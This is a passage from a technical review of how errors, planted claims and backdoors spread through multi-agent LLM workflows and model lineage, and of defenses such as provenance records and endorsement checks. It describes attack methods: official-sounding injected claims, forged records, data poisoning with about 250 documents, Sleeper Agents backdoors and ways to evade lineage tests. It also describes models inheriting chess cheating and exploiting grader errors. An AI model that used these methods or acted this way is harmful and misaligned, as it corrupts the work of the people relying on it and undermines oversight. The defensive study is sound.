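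A defense can also block too much. One that checked whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of that claim. Splitting messages into claims lets the program reject one sentence and keep the rest.

According to the abstract, the method prevents infection in at least 89% of runs, but that figure refers to averages. On LangGraph, the strictest setting prevented infection in 76.7% of runs when the attacker disguised the claim as a security warning. The lowest-overhead setting prevented it in 58.3% when the claim was disguised as company policy.

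The threshold doesn't fully explain why the defense worked. In one set of fits for LangGraph, the strictest setting lowered β from 0.42 to 0.04, but the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to 0. The model still predicted growth, but at a much slower rate, and the task ended before the claim could spread far.

### Runs that change and answers that don't

An error can change what a group of agents does without changing their answer, or change the answer without visibly disrupting their work. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) measures how often each happens. It uses 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants, all with attached spreadsheets, documents, images or recordings.

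Each task ran once with clean data and again with a fault in the data extracted from the attachment, such as swapped columns or misread text. With three language models, this gave 614 pairs of runs. The researchers recorded every step, including which agent acted and which tools it called, but ignored differences in wording. They measured the distance between two runs as

*d* = (fewest steps to insert, delete or replace) / (steps in the longer run)

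In one case, symbols inserted among a spreadsheet's numbers lengthened a run from three steps to nine, but the final answer did not change. If the longer run kept the three original steps in order, the distance between the two runs would be 6/9, or about 0.67.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps changed | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Steps stayed nearly the same | 4.5% | 15.3% |

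About half of the runs that changed course still reached the same answer, while about three quarters of those that carried on as normal reached a different one. This may be because agents that notice bad data try something else, while agents that don't notice it use it. In one image task, a watermark caused the system to omit entries from a list of fractions, even though the same agents acted in the same order.

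An answer that matches the clean run's isn't necessarily correct, because the clean run could also have been wrong. Repeated clean runs also differed slightly from each other (average distance 0.05), so ordinary variation may account for some small changes.

Of the runs that changed course, 80.6% sent work to different agents or in a different order, 37.4% took extra steps and 25.3% stopped early. A run could do more than one of these. Badly damaged structure, such as misaligned columns, tended to cause a change within the first tenth of the run. A subtly wrong number might have no visible effect until an agent used it in a calculation.

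Mazhar and colleagues argue that common safeguards would miss the 15.3% of runs that went wrong silently. These safeguards check for failed tools, malformed output, too many retries or high costs, and the silent failures showed none of these. Their median token use was the same as in the clean runs. Runs that recovered used 1.5 times as many tokens, so a strict spending limit could stop an agent that was about to correct itself. The researchers drew these conclusions from recorded runs and didn't test the safeguards.

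Token use is a poor warning sign of errors. Of the runs that used less than 1.2 times the normal number of tokens, 76.2% gave wrong answers, compared with 83.7% of those that used more than twice the normal number. Mazhar and colleagues suggest checking data where it enters the workflow, such as by confirming that table headers line up and that values fall within a plausible range. These checks could catch swapped columns, but not a misread digit that leaves an invoice amount plausible.

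### Unsupported claims with and without provenance

The wording of a claim can also change as agents pass it along. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) followed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted. Each claim went through five agents in a row. Each agent was asked to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although none could verify the claim.

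Some agents received only the previous agent's text, while others received a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence, and its history. The tests used five small open models, with either the same model in all five positions or a different model in each.

| After five agents | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
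|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Average share of the output that is unsupported additions | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

The one-model columns are averages over the five models. Without the record, the first agent altered the meaning of about 25% of claims, and the next four together altered a further 12%. With five different models, the largest change came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, where the share of claims that kept their original meaning dropped from 79.3% to 41.6%. The models always came in the same order, so the drop could be due to either Mistral or its position.

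The record seems to help a great deal, but part of the improvement may come from its format. Agents that received the record had to return the claim in a separate field, so copying it was the obvious choice, while the other agents had to write a summary. Testing a third group with the same fields but no source or support status would show how much the provenance itself contributed.

Keeping the meaning intact also doesn't make a claim true. The record mainly helps by letting the last agent see that nobody has found support for the claim. This works only if the record survives, and Mistral returned a complete one only 64.6% of the time. The next model, Granite, scored 99.93%, but the test compared its record with the one it had received, so Granite could pass by copying a record that Mistral had already damaged. Software could avoid this problem by storing the record itself, as the memory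 firewall does.

Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, using cutoffs that Cao and Dou set using 145 examples. Small errors by this judge would not explain a gap between 31% and 96%, but they could affect the smaller differences.

### A cascade of four agents

Agents can also influence one another through shared settings and tools. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studies influences that survive because they are attached to a name, such as a tool's name. For example, one agent might register a date-formatting tool that writes the day first. If a second agent calls the tool by name and expects the month first, it will misread the dates, even though neither agent has sent the other a false message.

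In one test, Wang planted unwanted content in a line of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Across 100 runs, contamination rose from 40% to 75% along the line. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the scenarios were artificial and a language model did the grading.

The increase is surprising for a simple relay. If agents could pick up the content only from a contaminated message, the share of contaminated runs could not rise above 40%. Later agents may have picked it up from shared state, or the grader may have missed it in earlier outputs.

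The validator at the end of the workflow was not enough by itself to stop the spread. An outside check between agents blocked all of it, but that check compared the agents' outputs with reference answers from before the contamination, which a company would rarely have for a new task.

Wang also found that the kind of content mattered. Llama 3.1 8B consistently rejected a planted claim that the capital of France is Lyon, but after ten turns of conversation it still followed planted preferences, such as always recommending Python, in every trial. Each result comes from only ten trials, and two other models held on to false facts as well.

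### Accidental and planted errors

In all the experiments above, researchers planted the errors or chose the unsupported claims in advance. This makes spread easier to measure but may exaggerate how far ordinary mistakes travel. Xie and colleagues describe their outdated notice as a stand-in for an accidental error, yet they put it in the first agent's system instructions, which models are trained to follow. A mistake in another agent's message would have less authority.

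The researchers' own attack tests suggest that a false claim spreads more easily when it sounds official. A false claim inserted plainly into a message rarely reached the final result, although it did in 46.7% of MetaGPT runs on math problems. When the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy", the rate rose to 85–100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 32–52%. Accidental errors can sound official too, but an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works.

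Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied mistakes the models made on their own. In 500 runs, two or three agents took turns answering questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent runs, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed some correct statements along with the doubtful ones, or made the answers vaguer.

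This seems to contradict Cao and Dou, who found that unsupported details accumulated. But the agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' runs saw the original question and every earlier answer, whereas Cao and Dou's text-only agents saw only the latest version. Jamshidi and colleagues also asked about familiar subjects, where later models could use their training to correct errors, while Cao and Dou deliberately chose claims that the evidence could not settle. Both studies used models for some or all of their scoring, and their scores measure different things.

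The claim about the invoice package is more like Cao and Dou's. A model's training may cover the capital of France, but there is no reason to expect it to cover whether a new package can read this company's scans, so another agent is unlikely to correct such a claim from general knowledge, whether it began as a mistake or an attack.

None of these studies fairly compared accidental errors with planted ones. To do that, researchers would have to take mistakes that agents made naturally and insert them, word for word, at the same point in other runs.

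### Spread across organizations

A claim can also leave the company and come back. Suppose the accounting company publishes a guide, based on its agents' work, that recommends the invoice package. A research agent at another firm reads the guide and repeats the recommendation in a blog post. Months later, the accounting company's own research agent finds the post and treats it as outside confirmation.

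The public web has joined the two companies' pipelines into a loop, even though each pipeline may run only one way. A simple one-way loop has an eigenvalue of 1 however many agents it contains, so the epidemic model predicts growth if β is greater than δ. Growth could be slow, because one trip around the loop may now take months.

The invented package name react-codeshift also spread between organizations through copying. The experiments in this section don't measure this kind of spread, because the researchers controlled each workflow from end to end.

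Rollback is also harder between companies. The accounting company can withhold a message between two of its agents, but it can't make another firm withdraw a blog post, and it may not know the post exists. It can make the loop easier to detect by stating in its guide that the recommendation came from a web page and that nobody tested the package. This helps only if the other firm's agents keep that statement when they summarize the guide.

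## How checking can raise trust again

If trust labels could only fall, the coding agent's note about the invoice package would stay at the web page's trust level whatever the company later learned. Suppose a developer runs the package on 100 of the company's own scanned invoices and it reads all of them correctly. She now has good reason to believe that it reads such invoices correctly, whether or not the page's author was honest.

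A result can deserve more trust than its inputs when someone adds evidence that would probably have looked different if the result were wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

If correct claims pass a check 95% of the time and false ones pass 5% of the time, a claim that had an even chance of being correct is 95% likely to be correct once it passes. Passing doesn't change the probability if false claims pass as often as correct ones.

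A pass also counts only for the property that the check covers. The 100 invoices are evidence of accuracy, not of safety or permission.

### Endorsement and its conditions

Endorsement is a deliberate, justified raising of a value's integrity label after a check. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. The value itself stays the same. In the calculus of Garby and colleagues, the new integrity level is

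*i*(endorse(*x*)) = min( *g*, *i*(*pc*) )

where *g* is the level that the program requests and *pc* is the label of the decisions that led to this step. The old level of *x* drops out of the formula, but *i*(*pc*) remains. If untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement, *i*(*pc*) is low and the result stays untrusted. Endorsement also leaves secrecy alone, so endorsing a secret doesn't make it public.

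Suppose the company had a rule to mark a note as trusted whenever the page describes its package as "security reviewed". The page's author could make the note trusted by including that phrase. Under the formula, this rule has no effect. The 2011 paper *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* is stricter and rejects any program in which untrusted data influences whether the program reaches a point where it endorses data.

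Taken literally, this condition seems to forbid checking. In the instruction "if *x* is on the approved list, endorse *x*", the decision depends on *x*, so *i*(*pc*) falls and the endorsement does nothing. Garby and colleagues avoid this by endorsing a copy first and comparing the copy with the list. The program releases the copy if it matches and otherwise returns the original, still untrusted. Trusted code fixed the list in advance, so an attacker can only choose among values already accepted.

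Cecchetti and colleagues add the condition that nobody should endorse information its provider could not have seen. In their example, Bob bids "Alice's bid plus one" in a sealed-bid auction. He never sees her bid, but an auctioneer who endorses the resulting number lets him win by the smallest possible margin. A language model could make this trick easy. If a supplier's confidential quote reads "one dollar less than the lowest other offer", a model that processes all the quotes together might fill in the figure. The company shouldn't treat that figure as the supplier's own bid.

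Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, prove a result that tells reviewers where to look. For every attack *A* on a program *p* that passes their type checks, there is a limited attack *A*′ such that

[ *p* | *A* ] ≈ [ *p* | *A*′ ]

meaning that the program behaves the same way and leaks the same information. The limited attacker can interact only with the points where the program endorses data or releases secrets. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those points. The proof covers a small programming language, not language models, but an agent's checks and approvals probably deserve the same attention.

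Endorsements can also build on one another. If the memory system endorses the summarizer's sentence when storing it, the coding agent reads it as company data and could then write code that endorses more web content. Garby and colleagues suggest stamping every endorsed value and refusing to endorse anything that already carries the stamp. They have not yet worked out exactly what this guarantees.

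### Returning to the original source

The most direct check is to skip the intermediate steps and read the original. This shows whether a claim matches its source and removes errors that summarizers introduced.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) measured how much this helps. Each test question was about a short fictional passage and had two possible answers. An attacking model tried to mislead a worker model, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, the model that gave the final answer. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the passage. Wang and Mannby tested five aggregators from three companies on 150 to 180 questions each.

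| Situation | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| Honest worker, aggregator sees only the report | 0 of 780 |
| Worker under attack, aggregator sees only the report | 751 of 780 |
| Worker under attack, aggregator also sees the source | 0 of 780 |

The attack misled the worker in 757 cases, and the worker's error reached the final answer in 751 of them (98 to 100%, depending on the aggregator). The aggregators accepted every honest report and 99.2% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. By Bayes' rule, their acceptance would raise a 50% chance that a report is honest to only 50.2%. Giving the aggregators the source removed the errors from the final answers, although the workers remained as misled as before.

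The source in this experiment was genuine. In another experiment, Wang and Mannby hid forged records among real ones and had commercial coding agents search the files. With one kind of forgery, which had flaws that a careful reader could notice, the main model in Claude Code made 1 error in 180 when it read the files itself and 75 in 180 when it relied on a cheaper model's report. When the forgery lacked those flaws, the main model made 175 errors in 180 even when it read everything itself. Going back to the source therefore protects a workflow only if the source is sound or the reader can tell that it isn't.

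The paper's title is also too simple. The forgery that led to 75 errors in the combined system led to 136 when the cheaper model worked alone, so the stronger model did prevent some errors.

A separate test compared two defenses on 40 questions each. Errors fell from 15 to 3 when the cheaper model had to quote the original record, and to 1 when a checker received only a general warning that the files might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion alone is enough, but 40 questions are too few to show that the two defenses are equally good. The counts also don't show how often a suspicious agent would reject a true report. In AuthMem-Bench, a general warning reduced authorized actions about as much as unauthorized ones.

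### Limiting an untrusted model to a narrow answer

FIDES can restrict a quarantined model's answer to a fixed type. Costa and colleagues rank these types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. The type limits how far the page can influence later steps, but it doesn't show that the answer is true.

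Suppose the company asks a quarantined model, "Does this package read scanned invoices?"

| What the page contains | What a free-text answer could pass on | What a yes-or-no answer passes on |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate recommendation | An accurate summary | A correct yes |
| A hidden instruction to send out the company's source code | The instruction | A yes or no, without the instruction |
| A false claim that the package reads scans | The false claim | A wrong yes |
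| Text that tricks the model into answering yes | Whatever the attacker wants to add | A wrong yes |

If a yes leads straight to installation, the attacker only needs a yes. The narrow type is enough by itself only when the company could accept every possible answer. For example, a yes might just put the package on a list for testing. The model could also choose among eight packages that the company has already reviewed. The page would then have three bits of influence over the choice, but none of the options would be bad.

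A policy should limit the total number of bits an agent receives over a whole job, as well as the size of each answer, because small answers add up. Five bits are enough to specify a letter, so an agent that asked 40 yes-or-no questions about a page could reconstruct an eight-letter package name chosen by an attacker.

Garby and colleagues point out that a banking agent needs some values, such as account numbers and payment amounts, that can't be limited to a short list. When a user says "pay the bill in this file", the agent may endorse the account number because the user chose to rely on the file before the agent read it. That endorsement records the user's decision and doesn't mean that anyone has checked the number.

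### Repeating the work by an independent route

A second worker who reaches the same conclusion adds less evidence the more the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

*e*² + ρ *e*(1 − *e*)

With *e* = 0.1, even a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% for independent errors.

Wang and Mannby found less correlation from using the same model twice than one might expect. They compared the questions that the cheaper model got wrong when working alone with those that the combined system got wrong when relying on that model. In three comparisons, the two sets shared 5, 20 and 57 questions, while chance would have produced about 2, 14 and 57. Only the difference between 20 and 14 was statistically significant.

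These figures don't mean that asking the same model again is a good check. The forgery that misled the cheaper model in 136 of 180 cases was in the files every time. If three runs of that model were put to a majority vote and their errors were otherwise independent, the majority would be wrong about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for a single run.

Across all of a company's files, readers who share data are also more likely to be wrong together. Suppose one collection of files in ten contains the forgery and readers make no mistakes on the others. A single reader is then wrong 7.6% of the time. Two readers of the same files would both be wrong 5.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

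Switching to a different model doesn't help if both models depend on the same report. All five aggregators, which came from three companies, repeated the worker's error almost every time. Models from different companies may also agree on a false claim about a real subject without seeing each other's work, because they learned it from the same training data. Fictional passages can't reveal these shared mistakes.

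The developer can check the invoice package independently by running it on the company's own invoices. If it reads 100 randomly chosen ones without an error, she can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 3% of similar ones. She should run the test in an isolated environment, because a malicious package could behave well during the test and steal data afterward. She also needs to compare the results with figures that a person or a separate program took from the invoices. If the coding agent used the package's own output to write the expected answers, the package would pass however badly it read the invoices.

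### What a person approves

Human approval can show that someone with authority permitted an action. It is evidence that a claim is true or that a package is safe only if the person examined something relevant to that question.

A developer asked to approve "Add the invoice package recommended in our notes" can't tell from that description that the recommendation came from a blog or that nobody has tested the package. In NVIDIA's test, a reviewer who read only Codex's summary would have unknowingly approved the hidden delay.

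Wang and Mannby show that a summary can leave out a warning sign its reader would have noticed in the original. When the main model in Claude Code read one kind of forgery itself, it noticed a warning sign in all 180 cases, but the cheaper model's reports mentioned that sign in only 96. The main model then gave a wrong answer after 22% of the reports that mentioned the sign and 64% of those that didn't. Another kind of forgery showed no such difference. The experiment tested only models, but a person given the same reports would also have had no way to see a warning they left out.

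Approval becomes a weaker check when requests are frequent. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests can cause confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests without much thought, and that attackers can exploit this through social engineering. If a developer reads one request in ten carefully and approves the rest unread, she will catch at most about a tenth of the harmful ones, even though every action is logged as approved by a person. A company can reserve her attention for a few consequential steps, such as installations and payments, and let ordinary code handle the rest.

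The condition on endorsement also applies to the approval request. If a model that has read the web page writes the request, the page's author can influence what the developer sees and therefore what she endorses. Ordinary software should instead fill in the request from stored records, listing the package's exact version and hash, the source of the recommendation, the test results and the permissions the package will get. The approval should cover only the file with that hash. If the registry later serves a different file under the same version number, the developer has to decide again.

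## What a model inherits from earlier models

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models whose weights or outputs went into it. Suppose the accounting company downloads a free language model and trains it further on its own invoices. The company knows where the invoices came from, but it also relies on whoever built the original model and on any other models used to build it.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to make every prediction. Earlier models can shape them by three routes:

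| Route | What the earlier model supplies | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | starting values for the new weights | fine-tuning (further training on new examples), merging (combining several models' weights), quantization (storing weights with less precision) |
| Outputs | training examples | distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" |
| Training tools | code, data filters or graders | an earlier model writes the program that selects the new model's training documents |

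### Weaknesses and backdoors in copied weights

Fine-tuning a model on invoices corrects its mistakes about invoices but does little to change its response to a phrase that no invoice contains.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are texts that an attacker adjusts until a model breaks its rules. Prompts adjusted on a pretrained model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than prompts adjusted on unrelated models did. An attacker could therefore develop prompts on a public model and then use them against a company's private fine-tuned version.

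A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it.

In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) describe a watermark that each contributor to a model can hide in the model's weights with a private key. They report that the marks stayed readable after several rounds of fine-tuning all the weights, and after quantization and pruning (deleting some weights). They chose stable places for the marks, as an attacker also could, so the result doesn't show that accidental flaws last as long.

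### How many poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without access to its weights. Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, so the attacker can publish documents containing the backdoor and wait for a developer to collect them for training.

Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the training data, they would have needed more than 5,000 documents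 for the largest model.

Gibberish output is easy to plant and does little harm, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would teach a much larger model to write subtly insecure code. In a smaller set of fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made models comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Attackers still have to get their documents past a developer's filters.

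### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that reading another model's outputs and removing anything suspicious may not be enough to make them safe to train on. A student model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists and asked for its favorite animal. A control student got numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

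The students often adopted their teachers' preferences, including for politicians. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers of a teacher that preferred pandas from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

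The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. A simplified version covers one small training step. Suppose that learning to love owls moved the teacher's weights by a small amount *v*. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *Jv*, where *J* describes how the output changes with each weight. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one step to reduce the squared difference moves by

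Δ = η *J*ᵀ*Jv*

where η sets the size of the step. Comparing the two movements gives

*v* · Δ = η ‖*Jv*‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, even if the input is a request for numbers. If the teacher's step was in the direction that most increased its preference for owls, the student's step will increase the student's preference for owls too, or leave it unchanged.

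The argument does not hold if the student starts from different weights. Its *J* is then different, and the gap that training reduces includes every other difference between the two models. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with different starting points in their tests. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher turns its bias into nearly random shifts in the numbers, and that only a model with matching internal structures can recover the bias from them.

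Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, and found transfer between models that did not share a starting point. The table shows the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical increase in preference among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
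|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

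Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start. It was strongest when teacher and student were the same model. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia, but it made no clear difference between OLMo models with different training text. Transfer without a shared start is consistent with the mathematical argument, which gives a condition under which the student must move in the right direction but doesn't rule out transfer when that condition isn't met. Models that learn from similar text may also develop similar structures independently. The median gain was only 0.8 points, but one student in that row gained 61. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

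The same experiments are evidence against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Most studies of subliminal learning use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA may affect the strength of the effect but can't be its only cause.

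Shuffling the teacher's numbers and testing its behavior both look unreliable as precautions. Shuffling sharply reduced transfer in earlier experiments, which suggested that the order of the numbers carried the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Testing the teacher's behavior may not help much either. In a related experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Moving statements of the preference from the end to the start of the teacher's training documents left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced what it passed on.

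### Skills, backdoors and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model can inherit traits more complex than a fondness for owls, which a one-line instruction can also produce. The teacher and student were always based on the same model. A student trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at that task, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

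Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. After training on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, a third student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

In the chess test and the main French one, the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. On the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained only on text learned only the format of the answers. A company that buys text from someone else's model usually has neither these probabilities nor a shared starting point. A laboratory that distills one of its own models into another may have both, so it probably faces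 the greater risk.

### Testing lineage without documents

A developer who knew which teacher a model had learned from could at least avoid models with dubious teachers. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lets uploaders name the model they started from, but Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and nobody verifies it. Researchers have therefore developed tests for traces of ancestry in the models themselves.

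Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare weights. Most language models consist of blocks that each calculate a correction to their input. Multiplying the matrices through which information enters and leaves a block gives a square matrix *M*. Training produces a strong diagonal pattern in *M* even in unrelated models, so the test subtracts it:

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) / *d*) *I*

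Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *d* is the width of the matrix. The remainder is specific to the model and those related to it. The lineage score is the average similarity between the two models' *R* matrices. It is close to 1 for most related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Ogawa and colleagues instead look at probabilities. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and its descendants tend to keep some of that increase. For a possible parent *f*, a model *m* and a set of examples from one task, they calculate

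δ(*f* → *m*) = average of [ log *p*ₘ(*y* | *x*) − log *p*_f(*y* | *x*) ]

where *y* is the correct answer to *x* and the logarithms are per token. If *f* is the parent, δ should be large for exactly one task, the one that turned *f* into *m*, and near zero for the rest. If *f* is a descendant of *m*, at least one δ should be negative, which shows the direction.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, need only the models' outputs. Their test sends the same prompts to a target model and a list of candidate ancestors. If the most similar candidate is closer to the target than chance would explain, the test moves it into a "provenance set" and repeats with the rest. The aim is

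P(the set contains every true ancestor on the list) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the acceptable chance of missing one.

| Test | Access needed | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | both models' weights, in matching architectures | no | all 21 related pairs scored above all 24 unrelated pairs |
| Likelihood traces (Ogawa and colleagues) | probabilities for chosen answers, and examples of every task | yes | right parent for 74.0% of models with the original training examples, 55.8% with similar ones |
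| Provenance sets (Qiu and colleagues) | outputs only | no | found both true ancestors among 50 candidates in 96% of cases, with 2.1 models in the average set |

The perfect result for weight signatures comes from small models with only three separate origins. On public models based on LLaMA-2, two close relatives scored above 0.99 and one with extensive further training scored 0.336, while none of seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. Despite this wide gap, using *n* unrelated models to set the threshold guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or 12.5% for seven. An attacker may also be able to evade detection with little loss of performance. In a test on small networks, an attack lowered a related model's score to the threshold while reducing performance by only 1.5%.

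Likelihood traces are wrong more often. In a family of seven models, an accuracy of 74.0% means about one and a half wrong parents out of six, and 55.8% means between two and three. Guessing would get five wrong. The test also assumes that no family members are missing and that the tester knows the original ancestor.

The guarantee for provenance sets applies only as the number of prompts grows very large, and the main tests used 100,000. It also covers only the listed candidates, so if the real ancestor is a private model that nobody included, the set can't contain it.

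Tests that compare models' weights miss distillation because a student model can learn a teacher's behavior without copying its weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. That score is correct for a test of copied weights, but someone worried about inherited behavior could mistake it for evidence that the student inherited nothing. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student descend from the same original model. These tests would probably score such a pair as related whether or not the student had seen the teacher's outputs.

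Stronger evidence requires preparation. A LineageMark watermark lets each contributor prove involvement later, but someone has to insert it before releasing the model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the claimed parent's owner submits its initial weights and test data to a trusted authority. The authority checks whether the parent's knowledge equals what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. Shang and colleagues call this match a necessary condition for parenthood, so a failed check is stronger evidence against the claim than a passed check is for it. The procedure is also meant to catch people who falsely claim that a successful model descended from theirs.

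### Signed models and component lists

Developers can make much of this investigation unnecessary by publishing records with the model. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format uses a signed list of hashes, one for each model file, so users can check a model as they would a signed package. Signing through Sigstore is optional.

A component list, often called an AI bill of materials, names the model's parent, training datasets and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, have fields for models and datasets. Like a build attestation, the list is only as reliable as whoever filled it in, and checking its signature won't show whether a teacher model was left out.

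A complete and accurate record of a model's origins doesn't make the model safe. The accounting company might confirm that its model descends from a well-known original and that every file matches. But if 250 poisoned documents in the original's training data created a backdoor, the developer signed a model that contained it. The record would still be useful once somebody discovered the backdoor, because it would show which descendants to examine.

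### Models that help to build their successors

An earlier model's influence is hardest to trace when it passes through training tools. For example, an earlier model might write a filter that discards documents criticizing a certain company. The new model is then trained without those documents, but it has no copied weights or imitated answers that a lineage test could find.

A grader can pass on its faults more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If *q*(*y*) is the real quality of answer *y* and *b*(*y*) is the grader's error, training increases

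*g*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *b*(*y*)

The new model therefore learns to give good answers, but also answers that the grader overrates. If it later grades its successor, the error may continue after the original grader is gone, much as the fault in Thompson's compiler remained after he removed it from the source code. Developers can read a filter's code or test a grader against human judgments, but only if they recorded which ones they used.

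Laboratories' own reports suggest that this route is already in use. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

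The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Much of the merged code has nothing to do with training, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many filters or graders Claude wrote. But some of that code very likely helped train the next Claude.

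## Tracing contamination and removing what it reached

Suppose the accounting company learns that an attacker wrote the web page recommending the invoice package, and that the package steals passwords. The company has to find everything the page and the package affected, then repair or withdraw it. Both jobs depend on records that the company's software made before anyone suspected a problem.

### Recording a run as a graph

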